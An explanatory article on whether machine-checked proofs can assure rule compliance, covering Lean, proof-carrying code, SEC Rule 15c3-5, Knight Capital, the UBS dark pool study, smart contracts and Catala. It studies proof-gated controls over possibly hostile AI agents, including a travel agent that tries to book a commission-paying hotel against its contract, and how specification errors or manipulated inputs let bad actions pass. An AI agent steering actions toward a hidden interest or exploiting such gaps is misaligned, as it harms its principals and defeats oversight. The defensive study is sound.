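# Can a model's own proof that it follows the rules count as assurance?

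## What a machine-checked proof of compliance is

A machine-checked proof of compliance is a mathematical argument that an action or a piece of software obeys a stated rule, detailed enough for a computer program to verify every step. Engineers have used such proofs where testing cannot cover every case. *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (Barendregt, 2007) cites the arithmetic unit of a processor and the software that runs driverless metro trains in Paris. AI systems can now write these proofs too, so a system can submit its action or code with a proof that it is allowed. Assurance means grounds, which others can inspect, for confidence that a system meets a stated requirement. The assured system is the one whose compliance is in question, and here it also writes the proof.

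### The 10% rule

A trading firm has the rule "no order may exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital". The example comes, slightly reworded, from Rashie (2026), in *Type-Checked Compliance*, a proposal under which an AI trading agent may place an order only after a proof check. With available capital of $50 million, the limit is $5 million. In whole dollars, a correct formal version of the rule is:

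10 × order ≤ capital

An order of $4.9 million passes because 49,000,000 ≤ 50,000,000 is true, while an order of $5.1 million fails because 51,000,000 ≤ 50,000,000 is false. An order of exactly $5 million also passes, which is correct because the rule forbids only orders that exceed the limit. Multiplying the order by ten keeps the arithmetic in whole numbers and avoids rounding, which is one way a formal version of the rule can go wrong.

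In Lean, a programming language that is also a tool for writing proofs, the rule and a proof about the smaller order take two lines:

```
abbrev Complies (order capital : Nat) : Prop := 10 * order ≤ capital
theorem order_ok : Complies 4900000 50000000 := by decide
```

The first line defines compliance for any two whole numbers (`Nat`). The second states that the $4.9 million order complies and proves it with the single word `decide`, which instructs Lean to settle the claim by calculation. Replacing 4900000 with 5100000 makes Lean report an error, but Lean will accept a proof that the $5.1 million order does not comply.

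Calculation can always settle a comparison between two known numbers. It cannot always settle richer rules, so a failed attempt at a proof may mean only that the author did not find one. Rashie's design labels any action that fails the check "Refuted". Blocking the action is the safe response in either case, but an auditor who reads "Refuted" in a log should not assume that someone proved a violation.

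### Proof assistant, kernel, axiom and trusted base

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, is software in which people or AI systems write formal statements and proofs. Authors seldom write a finished proof by hand. Instead, they give commands called tactics, such as `decide`. The Rocq Prover's *Core language* chapter explains that Rocq's tactics build up a "proof term", a single expression in a small core language, which the kernel then verifies. Lean works in the same way. The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that accepts or rejects a finished proof. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that, in proof assistants generally, if a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. A faulty tactic can therefore waste an author's time but should not make a false theorem pass.

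According to *Lean*, lecture notes by Freer and Subramanian (2026), Lean's reference kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, while Mathlib, the mathematical library that Lean users share, holds more than 266,000 theorems and 127,000 definitions. Nobody needs to take the theorems on trust, since the kernel can check them again. Rechecking does not remove the need to trust the definitions, because they determine what a theorem is about.

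A formal statement, also called a theorem statement, therefore includes both the sentence a proof establishes and every definition that sentence uses. For the order above, it includes the definition of `Complies` and Lean's definitions of whole numbers, multiplication and "less than or equal to". *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* gives the example of a proof assistant whose "integer multiplication" is not integer multiplication. Its kernel could accept proofs without any logical error, but they would all be about the wrong operation. A specification is the set of formal statements meant to capture what a rule requires. Faithfulness is whether a formal statement means what the rule means. The kernel cannot settle that question, because it compares a proof with a statement and has no access to what the compliance officer intended. Freer and Subramanian call this gap specification risk.

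An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Ordinary work in Lean uses three standard ones. Propositional extensionality makes logically equivalent propositions equal. Quotient soundness lets mathematicians treat related objects as one, as when they build the integers from pairs of natural numbers. The axiom of choice supplies an element of any collection known not to be empty. An author can also declare new axioms, and a theorem that depends on one holds only if the axiom does. If someone declares as an axiom that every order complies, proving that the $5.1 million order complies becomes trivial. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes the command `#print axioms`, which lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

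The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement. A component belongs to it if an error in that component could mislead the recipient, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust it.

### Why finding is hard and checking is easy

Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every statement of predicate logic (the standard logic of "all" and "some"), whether it has a proof. Barendregt infers that some short statements have only enormously long proofs. If every provable statement had a proof shorter than some limit calculable from the statement's length, a machine could try every text up to that limit and report whether any was a proof, which Turing showed to be impossible. There is therefore no general point at which a search can stop and conclude that no proof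 exists. To check a given proof, by contrast, a program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by one of a short list of rules.

Someone must still verify the program that checks the proof. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn required that such a program be small enough for a person to verify its code by hand, a requirement now called the de Bruijn criterion. The Paris metro project shows why it is needed. Its engineers had to prove about 25,000 propositions with an automatic prover, and they added rules of inference to make the prover stronger. Barendregt reports that, without special care, 2% to 5% of the added rules were flawed and led to incorrect statements.

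Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes a later formulation of the de Bruijn criterion by Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk, in which anyone who doubts a verified proof can check it with a small program of their own. That requires the proof assistant to store the complete low-level proof. Robin Milner's machine in the early 1970s had too little memory for this, so he devised the LCF architecture, in which the software performs each step and keeps only the resulting theorem. The programming language guarantees that only the rules of logic can create an object of type "theorem". Paulson regards the two designs as rival ways to the same end, but they differ for someone who receives a proof from outside, because a system that keeps no proof can't provide one for independent checking.

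George Necula and Peter Lee applied the asymmetry between finding and checking to untrusted software. In proof-carrying code, the supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program is safe, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, describe the exchange in three steps:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It includes a procedure that computes, from any program, the logical statement that must be true for that program to be safe.
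2. The supplier writes the program, computes its statement and proves it.
3. The recipient takes the program as delivered, computes the statement again, and checks the attached proof against the result.

The recipient recomputes the statement that must be proved, so a supplier gains nothing by attaching a valid proof of a different statement. Changing the program usually changes the statement, and the old proof then no longer fits. Tampering can go undetected only if the altered program still obeys the policy.

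Necula and Lee tried the method on four packet filters, short routines that decide which network traffic an application wants to see. The longest had 47 instructions. When their prover needed no help from the programmer, it found a proof in about 5 to 10 seconds, and checking took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, so the search took thousands of times as long as the check. The checker was about five pages of C. They described their prover as a toy and said that automating proof-writing was one of the most serious obstacles to practical use of the method. AI systems that write proofs address that obstacle directly.

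The method is under active development for Linux, which lets users load small programs into the core of the operating system after an automatic safety analysis. The analysis is coarse and rejects some safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The analysis bounds both the starting point and the length of the second record between 0 and 800, adds the upper bounds to get 1,600, and rejects the program. A proof of 33 steps and 852 bytes shows that the starting point and the maximum length always add up to exactly 800. A short list of rules makes a correct checker for such proofs feasible, but programmers can still get it wrong. *Keel* also reports 13 bugs in an existing checker, about 5,000 lines of C, and shows that a forged proof could get an unsafe program accepted.

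### Proofs about an action, a program or a model

The theorem about the $4.9 million order covers only that order, and the trading agent's next order needs its own proof. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system built on proofs of this kind. An AI agent works inside a controlled environment, the Airlock, and must attach a proof to every operation it requests. In the main example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip under a contract that caps spending at €2,000 and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the statement to be proved is false and the booking fails. The appointed expert, itself an AI model, then rates the hotel 5, below the minimum, and the agent books another hotel, rated 8, for €900. The Airlock never needs to detect the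 agent's motive. Because its records include the running total, proofs about single bookings also keep the whole trip within budget.

A proof about a program covers every run at once. Suppose the model writes a gate, a short program that takes an order and a capital figure and returns "accept" or "reject". The statement to prove is then:

for every order and every capital: if gate(order, capital) = accept, then 10 × order ≤ capital

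One proof settles this for all whole numbers, which no test suite can do. The proof holds only for the exact code in the statement, so a revised gate needs a new proof. A gate that rejected every order would also satisfy the statement. This approach is used commercially for Cedar, the language in which Amazon Web Services customers write rules about who may access what. According to Freer and Subramanian, Cedar's developers maintain a 1,700-line model of it in Lean and 5,700 lines of proofs about that model, and the work exposed four bugs that testing had missed. The production software is a separate 15,700-line Rust program, so the proofs don't cover it directly. The developers compare it with the Lean model through 100 million tests a night.

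A proof about the AI model itself would have to show that no input could make the model place an order above the limit. This is not practical today for a large language model. Its behaviour comes from arithmetic on billions of learned numbers, with no written logic for a proof to follow, and the statement to be proved would need a formal description of every situation the model might face. Ciliberto and colleagues list "a verification of the model" among the common misreadings of their work. Their guarantee holds for every agent, including a hostile one, because it assumes nothing about the agent. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) also restricts only the proposed actions that need a certificate, not how the agent works inside.

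Proofs about programs have been used in practice the longest. Proofs about single actions are technically feasible, and trivial for a rule as simple as the 10% limit, but there is less published evidence for them. Rashie proposes an architecture but reports no measurements of it, and takes the speed figures from Cedar. A claim that a model has proved that it follows the rules can reasonably mean that a particular order or piece of code follows them. It gives no grounds for predicting what the same model will do through a channel that the check does not cover.

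### The five items someone must supply

Any proof of compliance involves five items, and each of them has to come from somewhere.

| Item | For the 10% rule | Result of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | 10 × order ≤ capital | The proof establishes something other than the rule |
| Action or code | The $4.9 million order, or the gate | The proof describes one thing and the firm runs another |
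| Proof | `decide`, or a longer argument | The checker rejects it |
| Checker | Lean's kernel | A false statement may pass |
| Input data | Capital of $50 million and the dollar value of the order | The theorem is true of figures that are not |

A sound checker rejects an erroneous proof, but it can still accept a proof when the statement or the input data is wrong. If the firm's available capital is actually $40 million, the limit is $4 million and the $4.9 million order breaks the rule, yet 49,000,000 ≤ 50,000,000 is still a theorem. The dollar value of the order may also be uncertain. The sample order in Rashie's paper is for 50,000 Apple shares at the market price, so someone has to supply a price before the order can be compared with the limit. Barendregt argues more generally that proofs apply to mathematical descriptions of a product and its desired behaviour, and that the match between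 those descriptions and reality needs separate support.

Of the five, the action or code necessarily comes from the assured system. The proof may come from it too, and proof-carrying code depends on allowing this. In the project that *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes, no person reviews any proof, and trust rests on the kernel and the statement. The source of the statement varies more. Necula and Lee have the recipient compute it, and the Airlock forms it from a contract that the parties have signed. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) lets AI agents write all the code and proofs but admits a specification to the trusted base only after human review. Rashie has an AI model, though not the one that trades, translate the firm's written policy into Lean, and acknowledges that this translation is the design's main weakness.

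## How finance uses formal proof and certified code

In the United States, a firm that sends orders to a stock exchange must already check them automatically before they reach the market. This requirement comes from Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. The rule does not mention formal proof, but it determines what a proof about an order would have to cover and who may run the check.

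### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The rule applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, when they have direct access to a trading venue. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), they must maintain controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of that access. The controls must be designed to:

- reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, in the aggregate for each customer and for the firm
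- reject orders with an inappropriate price or size, and orders that look like duplicates
- block orders that fail a legal requirement that applies before entry, or that involve securities the person may not trade
- restrict the trading systems to people and accounts that the firm has authorized
- send reports of completed trades to surveillance staff immediately.

The words "in the aggregate" expose a gap in the 10% rule. Suppose the firm records its available capital as $50 million each morning and does not update the figure during the day. Eleven orders of $4.9 million each comply one by one, yet together they come to $53.9 million, more than all the capital the firm has. Updating the figure after every order does not solve the problem. An order of the maximum size leaves 90% of the remaining capital, so after 22 such orders less than a tenth of the original $50 million is left. An aggregate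 limit needs a statement with a running total:

committed + order ≤ threshold

Here "committed" has to include orders that the firm has sent but that have not yet traded.

The broker-dealer must also have "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, interprets this as the ability to monitor the controls directly and the exclusive ability to adjust them in real time. A broker-dealer may pay another company to design, build and maintain the technology, but that company must be independent of the customers whose orders the technology checks. The SEC rejected some commenters' argument that a customer's own technology could be just as effective, because customers would then be developing the tools to "police themselves". It also expects the broker-dealer to investigate for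 itself, rather than rely only on a customer's word that a supplier is independent or a supplier's word that its product works, even if the supplier is an exchange.

There is one exception. A broker-dealer may use a written contract to hand specific regulatory controls to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer and is better placed to apply them. The exception does not cover credit and capital limits.

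Suppose a hedge fund's AI agent sends orders through a broker-dealer and attaches a proof to each one. The release does not discuss proofs, but its reasoning suggests that the broker-dealer could use them if it set the formal limit, supplied the capital figure and ran a checker the fund had not helped build. If the fund supplied the checker or the formal limit, it would be policing itself. The rule also applies when a broker-dealer's own AI agent trades the firm's money, but the independence requirement concerns customers, so the rule does not require the firm to get the control from a different model or supplier.

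Some details of these requirements may soon change. *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary of a June 2026 proposal, lists Rule 15c3-5 among several rules that would need conforming amendments if the SEC repeals Rule 611, a separate trading rule.

### Knight Capital

The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, a broker-dealer that handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. A software failure on 1 August 2012 cost Knight more than $460 million, and the firm then paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

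The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a router, a program that takes a customer's order and sends smaller orders to trading venues until it has filled the original. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete and did not retest the function. In July 2012 a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete and kept sending smaller orders.

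While processing 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes, for more than 397 million shares. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but nobody acted on them.

Knight had controls against erroneous orders, but most examined orders before they reached the router. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A correct proof that each of the 212 customer orders obeyed a size limit would have prevented nothing. Checking the size of each order as it left the router would not have helped much either, because the trades averaged about 100 shares. An enforced limit on the running total would have worked better. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions built up, but no automatic control enforced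 it.

The SEC also criticized how Knight had assessed its own controls. The firm had largely listed them and confirmed that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Someone who receives a set of valid proofs can make the same mistake by checking each one without asking which failures the proofs don't cover.

### Trading venues: Imandra and the UBS dark pool

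A trading venue's rules for ranking and matching orders are precise enough to allow formal proofs about them, and mistakes in them can be expensive. The SEC (2015) announced that a subsidiary of the Swiss bank UBS would pay more than $14.4 million over its dark pool, a private venue that does not display the orders waiting in it. The dark pool had accepted orders priced in fractions of a cent, which regulations prohibited, and ranked them ahead of orders at legal whole-cent prices. UBS had also prevented orders placed through its own algorithms from trading with market makers and high-frequency firms, but did not disclose this restriction to all subscribers until about 30 months after launching it.

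Later that year, Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, analysed the dark pool's rules with Imandra, a programming language and reasoning engine that their company sells. They wrote the study for a UBS competition, which the company won, as Basar (2015) reported in *Financial Industry Looks to Automated Reasoning*. The study's claims about Imandra therefore deserve the same caution as claims in any sales document, although a reader can check the main finding by hand.

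Ignatovich and Passmore used about 800 lines of code to model how the dark pool prices, ranks and matches orders. They based the model on the description that UBS had filed publicly with the SEC in June 2015. They had not seen the production software and did not consult UBS. They also wrote all four properties for Imandra to prove, drawing on the SEC's complaints, their company's own collection of regulatory properties and a problem that emerged while they built the model. They left the exact wording of such properties for regulators and the industry to settle.

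One property was that, whatever state the venue starts in, no order with a fraction-of-a-cent price is left in the order book after it has processed all messages. Another was meant to rule out undisclosed trading restrictions. For best buy and sell orders whose prices allow a trade, it amounts to this:

for all situations S and T: if S and T agree on every disclosed restriction, then the orders trade in S exactly when they trade in T

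If a hidden restriction could block a trade, two situations that differ only in that restriction would have different outcomes, and the property would be false. A proof of the property would therefore be much stronger evidence than past trading records, from which it is hard to tell why two orders did not trade. The case study states both properties but does not report a completed proof of either.

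The main finding was that the model's ranking of orders by priority was not transitive. A ranking must be transitive, meaning that if A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. Imandra detected the violation within two seconds and produced a counterexample with an ordinary order and two conditional indications, all at the same price. Conditional indications are expressions of interest that do not yet commit the sender to trade.

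| | Arrival time | Outcome under the modelled rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary order | 237 | Ranks above the large indication, because ordinary orders come first when price and time are equal |
| Large indication | 237 | Ranks above the small indication, because quantity comes before time among indications |
| Small indication | 236 | Ranks above the ordinary order, because it arrived earlier |

The ranking is circular, so there is no correct way to sort the three. A sorting program would still produce a list, but customers could not predict which order would come first.

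The finding applies to Ignatovich and Passmore's reading of the document. They combined two sentences from it in one ranking function. The sentence that puts quantity before time describes how UBS invites the senders of indications to trade, while the sentence that favours ordinary orders describes priority more generally. Ignatovich and Passmore acknowledged that the filing was ambiguous and that their model might differ from what UBS intended, so the flaw may never have existed in the software. The SEC had penalized UBS for how it operated the dark pool in earlier years, not for this flaw.

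Another property failed for a different reason. It required an order to trade before another if its price was at least as good and the two had the same arrival time, quantity and restrictions. Imandra found that a customer could choose a setting that stops an order from trading when the customer's own price limit is worse than the midpoint of the market. An order held back by its owner's choice has not been treated unfairly, so the property seems to be missing an exception, and someone who knew the market had to recognize that.

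A formal model built from filings may also be wrong. In its order against UBS, the SEC found that an earlier filing was inconsistent and incomplete in what it said about orders priced in fractions of a cent. A proof based on that filing could have been valid for the dark pool it described, but UBS's actual dark pool worked differently.

*Formal Verification of Financial Algorithms* (Passmore and Ignatovich, 2017) presented the subject at an academic conference on automated reasoning. *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra* (Passmore, 2024) later described proof as one of four stages. A firm builds a model tied to its regulatory filings, proves properties derived from regulations, uses the model to generate tests for the production software, and audits live trading for departures from the verified design. The last two stages are necessary because the proof applies only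 to the model, not to the production software.

Other researchers have produced certified code for matching orders, which is code that comes with a proof of its correctness. They proved matching algorithms for auctions correct in Rocq and extracted programs in ordinary programming languages from the formal development. They also proved uniqueness theorems, which let a regulator detect violations automatically, without seeing the exchange's code, by running the verified program on the exchange's data and comparing the outputs.

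### Smart contracts

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. It holds digital assets and transfers them when its conditions are met. Often anyone can call it, including an attacker, and a completed transfer is hard to reverse. A proof is attractive here because it covers every possible sequence of calls.

Take a simple contract that stores deposits. It records a balance for each account and holds a reserve of coins. Its developer wants to prove that it can always pay everyone:

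balance₁ + balance₂ + … + balanceₙ ≤ reserve

The proof shows that the inequality is true at the start and that no call can make it false:

1. In a new contract, both sides are zero.
2. A deposit of x coins adds x to one balance and x to the reserve.
3. The contract allows a withdrawal of x coins only if the account's balance is at least x. The withdrawal subtracts x from that balance and from the reserve.

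The inequality therefore holds after any number of deposits and withdrawals. But suppose the developer forgot to make the contract check that the person withdrawing owns the account. A thief could empty every account and the theorem would remain true, because the balances and the reserve would fall together. The developer proved the contract solvent but never stated that only an account's owner may reduce its balance.

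A contract can also fail because its data is wrong. A lending contract might have a proof that no loan exceeds two thirds of the value of the borrower's collateral. A borrower could deposit 100 tokens worth $10 each, then manipulate the contract's price source to report $30 per token. The contract would value the collateral at $3,000 and lend $2,000. The loan would satisfy the proven limit because it is exactly two thirds of the reported value, but the collateral would be worth only $1,000.

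Arithmetic is another weak point, especially in automated market makers, which are contracts that trade one token for another at a price set by a formula. Rashie cites recent work in Lean on the economics of these contracts, including their trading fees. In the common constant-product design, the contract holds x of one token and y of another, and a trade without fees must leave x × y unchanged. If the contract holds 100 of token A and 100 of token B, a trader who adds 25 A may take 20 B, because 125 × 80 = 100 × 100.

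Now suppose the contract counts only whole tokens, rounds in the trader's favour, and recalculates the product from its current holdings before each trade:

1. The trader adds 1 A. The formula requires the contract to keep 10,000 ÷ 101, or about 99.01 B. It rounds this down to 99 and pays out 1 B.
2. The contract now holds 101 A and 99 B, and the product has fallen to 9,999.
3. The trader returns the 1 B. The formula requires the contract to keep 9,999 ÷ 100, or 99.99 A. It rounds this down to 99 and pays out 2 A.

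The trader has gained 1 A for nothing. Real contracts count in far smaller units, so each error is tiny, but an attacker can automate the trades. A proof about the formula with exact fractions would not reveal the problem, but trying to prove that the product never falls under the contract's whole-number arithmetic would, because the product falls in step 2.

Proofs like these are easiest to plan while a program is still being designed. In *Show Me The Money*, Tafese, Nukala and colleagues (2026) instead combined language models with PVS, an established proof assistant, to analyse mature C++ code, the core algorithm of the order book on the Stellar blockchain. They present the work as a way to understand existing software, a more modest aim than certifying that it obeys a rule.

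### The Lean-Agent Protocol

The 10% example comes from the Lean-Agent Protocol, Rashie's design for checking an AI agent's trades. The firm first prepares its policy:

1. A compliance officer writes the policy in English.
2. Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from the company Harmonic, translates it into Lean. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Aristotle produced machine-checkable solutions to five of the six problems.
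3. Lean compiles the translation, and Aristotle repairs any errors that Lean reports. The firm then stores the result in a collection called the Policy Environment.

The remaining steps take place every time the agent wants to act:

4. The agent requests a trade.
5. A program called the Orchestrator intercepts the request and adds current data, such as the firm's available capital.
6. The Orchestrator combines the request, the data and the stored policy into a conjecture that the trade complies.
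7. Lean tries to prove the conjecture. If it succeeds, the order goes to the market. If it fails, the gateway blocks the order and writes an error trace to the audit log.

Like the Airlock, the gateway does not depend on the trading agent's good behaviour. Rashie claims much more, including "absolute, binary certainty of compliance" at microsecond speed, but reports no experiment to support it. Rashie leaves the translation's error rates to a future pilot, in which the check would run alongside human compliance reviewers without blocking anything.

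The 5-microsecond figure borrowed from Cedar is the average time that Cedar's Lean model takes to evaluate one access request in differential testing, which compares the model with the production software. It does not include the time needed to find or check a proof that an order complies with a financial policy.

The design is also unclear about when the proofs get written. Rashie says that the slow work of writing them happens in advance and that only checking remains when an order arrives. But each new order needs its own proof, which must be produced when the order arrives. Elsewhere the paper assigns this task to `grind`, one of Lean's automatic tactics. `grind` should be quick for a simple limit, but nobody has shown how long it takes for a realistic set of policies. A firm could avoid the problem with a gate like the one described earlier, proved correct once for all orders.

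The certainty claim depends on the translation. According to Rashie, Lean's error messages let Aristotle correct its misunderstandings, and the output is then "guaranteed to be correct relative to the formalized problem statement". The last four words carry the difficulty. Aristotle could translate the 10% rule as:

order ≤ 10 × capital

Lean would compile this, and a firm with $50 million could place an order for $500 million. Lean can reject a false theorem because its proof fails, but a policy limit is a definition and has no proof to check. Rashie also describes the stored policies as axioms, which adds a risk because Lean does not check that axioms are consistent, and anything can be proved from contradictory ones. Writing each limit as a definition, as in the two-line example, avoids that risk.

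The "Refuted" label is misleading when Lean has merely failed to find a proof. It causes further trouble because a language model then turns the error trace into a plain-language explanation. A loan applicant could receive a notice saying that the application broke a rule when no one had established that. The remedy is for Lean to try to prove non-compliance as well. The log could then distinguish orders that comply, orders that violate the policy and orders for which neither proof succeeded. The gateway would still block the last two.

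To stop attackers from manipulating the translation, Rashie proposes a fixed table linking financial terms to Lean symbols. The paper also relies on a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access, to contain an attacker who gets past the translation. A sandbox can protect a firm's files and other software, but it can't stop a prohibited trade that the gateway has approved, because the system is designed to send approved trades to the market.

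The paper's legal argument has a similar weakness. Rashie argues that an AI filter that blocks 99.9% of prohibited trades fails the "exclusive control" standard of Rule 15c3-5 because some might get through. But "exclusive control" refers to who can monitor and adjust the controls, and the rule requires those controls to be "reasonably designed", not infallible. A proof check could meet that standard, but so could other methods. A proof about each order also would not satisfy the whole rule, which requires other things such as immediate trade reports to surveillance staff.

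Rashie also gets the history wrong by presenting the rule as a response to failures that include Knight Capital's loss. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and its main requirements applied from July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure. The adopting release described a similar accident, in which a faulty algorithm placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million in two minutes.

### Who wrote the statement, the code and the proof

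| Case | Statement | Code or action | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS dark pool | Ignatovich and Passmore | Ignatovich and Passmore wrote the model; they never saw the dark pool's own software | Imandra searched for proofs and found counterexamples to two of the four properties |
| Auction matching in Rocq | The researchers | Extracted from the researchers' formal development | The researchers |
| Stellar order book | Tafese and colleagues, using language models and PVS | An existing C++ program | Tafese and colleagues, using language models and PVS |
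| Lean-Agent Protocol (proposed) | Aristotle translates the firm's policy; the Orchestrator adds the order and current data | The trading agent proposes the order | Lean's automatic tactics |

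## How law and public administration use formal rules

Governments run computer programs to calculate taxes, family benefits, pensions and fines, and one mistake can affect many people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, faulty software at the US tax authority left nearly a million Americans with the wrong relief payment or none, according to *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021), which introduced a programming language of the same name for turning statutes into code. The language is meant for areas of law that amount to calculations, where the terms are well defined and officials seldom need to use judgement.

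Such statutes suit formalization because they already determine a result from a set of inputs. They are harder to formalize than the trading firm's 10% rule because legislatures tend to state a general rule and change it in later paragraphs.

### General rules and exceptions

Section 121 of the US Internal Revenue Code is a typical case. It lets people who sell their home exclude the profit from taxable income if they owned the home and used it as their principal residence for at least two of the five years before the sale. The next paragraph caps the exclusion at $250,000. A later one raises the cap to $500,000 for a married couple filing a joint return if at least one spouse meets the ownership test, both meet the residence test, and neither used the exclusion for another sale in the previous two years. If a couple does not meet all these conditions, their cap is the sum of what each spouse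 would get if unmarried.

Suppose the profit is $400,000 and the sellers meet every condition except, in the last row, the residence test for one spouse.

| Sellers | Cap | Taxable profit |
|---|---|---|
| One person | $250,000 | $150,000 |
| Married couple who both lived in the home | $500,000 | $0 |
| Married couple of whom only one lived in the home | $250,000 | $150,000 |

Ordinary logic is poorly suited to this way of drafting. The sentences "the cap is $250,000" and "if the couple qualifies, the cap is $500,000" contradict each other for every couple that qualifies. A programmer could add "unless the couple qualifies" to the first sentence, but would have to rewrite that sentence each time the legislature created another exception.

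Default logic avoids the problem by treating a general rule as one that holds unless an exception applies. Catala builds a version of it into the language, so the code can follow the order of the statute. Slightly simplified, the two caps become:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000
exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

Here `paragraph_A_applies` stands for the conditions on the couple. To find the cap, the program checks the exceptions first:

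1. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses its value.
2. If no exception applies, the program uses the general rule, provided that the rule's own conditions hold.
3. If two exceptions apply and the code ranks neither above the other, the program stops and reports a conflict.

Suppose the legislature added a $300,000 cap for farmhouses without mentioning married couples. A qualifying couple who sold a farmhouse would fall under both exceptions. The program would stop instead of choosing between $300,000 and $500,000, and a lawyer would have to decide which exception takes priority.

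### Code beside the law

A Catala file reproduces the statute paragraph by paragraph, with the code for each paragraph directly after it. Merigoux and colleagues found that lawyers in French agencies usually write a long specification in ordinary language, which programmers turn into code, often without looking at the statute again. *Catala* (2022), an article in the bulletin of the French computer science society, quotes an expression from the published income-tax program and notes that only the person who wrote it could tell which article of law it is supposed to represent.

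In the Catala method, a programmer writes the code with a lawyer beside them, and the pair must settle points that the statute leaves implicit. For example, Catala has no built-in "year" because years differ in length, so for Section 121 the pair wrote "two years" as 730 days, relying on a tax regulation that fixes a year at 365 days. They also had to make explicit that the periods of ownership and residence need not overlap. The pair covered about 15% of the section in four two-hour sessions.

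Merigoux and colleagues tested whether lawyers can read the resulting code. They gave 18 graduate law students, none of whom had programmed before, a short introduction to Catala and to Section 121, then showed them code with a "less than or equal" sign deliberately reversed. After a question-and-answer session, seven students said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required, but only two of those seven had spotted the error. The paper calls this very encouraging after a two-hour course, and it may be as a test of readability, but the other five certifications would have misled an assessor who relied on them. The study shows that a reviewer can find code readable and approve it without noticing an error. It was small and informal, and the students were French lawyers reading American tax law, so it does not show how often an experienced pair would miss such an error.

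### What the compiler proof covers

A compiler translates code from one programming language into another. Catala's compiler works in several stages, the most delicate of which replaces general rules and exceptions with constructs that ordinary programming languages have. Merigoux and colleagues used F*, a proof assistant, to prove this stage correct, meaning that if the original code evaluates to some value, the translated code evaluates to the matching value.

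The proof was harder than its authors expected. They first tried the standard theorem, in which the translated program matches every step of the original, but it is false for Catala because the translated program delays evaluating an exception until it needs the result. They proved instead that the translations of the program before and after each step eventually reach the same point. The finished proof is 3,500 lines of F* and took one person a month.

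The proof for Catala's compiler leaves out some features of the language and covers a model of the translation, not the compiler that people download. The corresponding part of the real compiler is about 100 lines long, and the authors compared it with the verified version by eye. Later descriptions of Catala tend to omit these limits.

Even a complete compiler proof would not show that the code matches the statute. Suppose the pair had written that *either* spouse must meet the residence test, although Section 121 requires both to meet it. The program would then give the couple in the last row of the table a cap of $500,000 and tax none of their profit, when $150,000 of it is taxable. A correct compiler would reproduce that mistake in every program it generated from the code. Someone who knows tax law has to find the mistake by checking the code against the statute.

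### French benefits and income tax

The Catala team also formalized the whole calculation of French family benefits, which depends on 27 articles of the Social Security Code. The program was about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. Its results matched those of the government's online simulator on the team's test cases. The simulator had no option for a child in the custody of social services, so the team read its source code, which is part of a project called OpenFisca. They found that the code applied an income cap to families with one child in France's overseas territories, although the law exempts them. OpenFisca corrected the error after the team reported it. Comparing outputs had not revealed the mistake because none of the test cases triggered it.

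Some accounts overstate this finding. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal for training legal AI, attributes the error to the software of the agency that pays the benefits. The original paper reports an error in the simulator's code and gives no evidence that any family received the wrong amount.

An earlier project dealt with income tax. The French tax authority writes its rules in M, a language it created in 1990, and the 2018 rules ran to about 92,000 lines. The authority had published most of these rules but not 35,000 lines of additional code needed to reproduce the calculation. Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020), in *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, worked out how M behaves and built a new compiler for it, Mlang. M has unusual rules, especially for boxes that a taxpayer leaves blank, and the team took over a year to work them out. One of their examples is a simplified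 tax break for large families:

```
TAXBREAK = if (CHILDRENCOUNT+0 > 2)
           then max(MINTAXBREAK, TAXOWED * 20 / 100)
           else MINTAXBREAK
```

In M, the "+0" turns a blank into a zero. Without it, comparing a blank with 2 gives a blank, so the whole formula does too. A taxpayer with no children who left the box empty would then get a blank instead of the minimum tax break.

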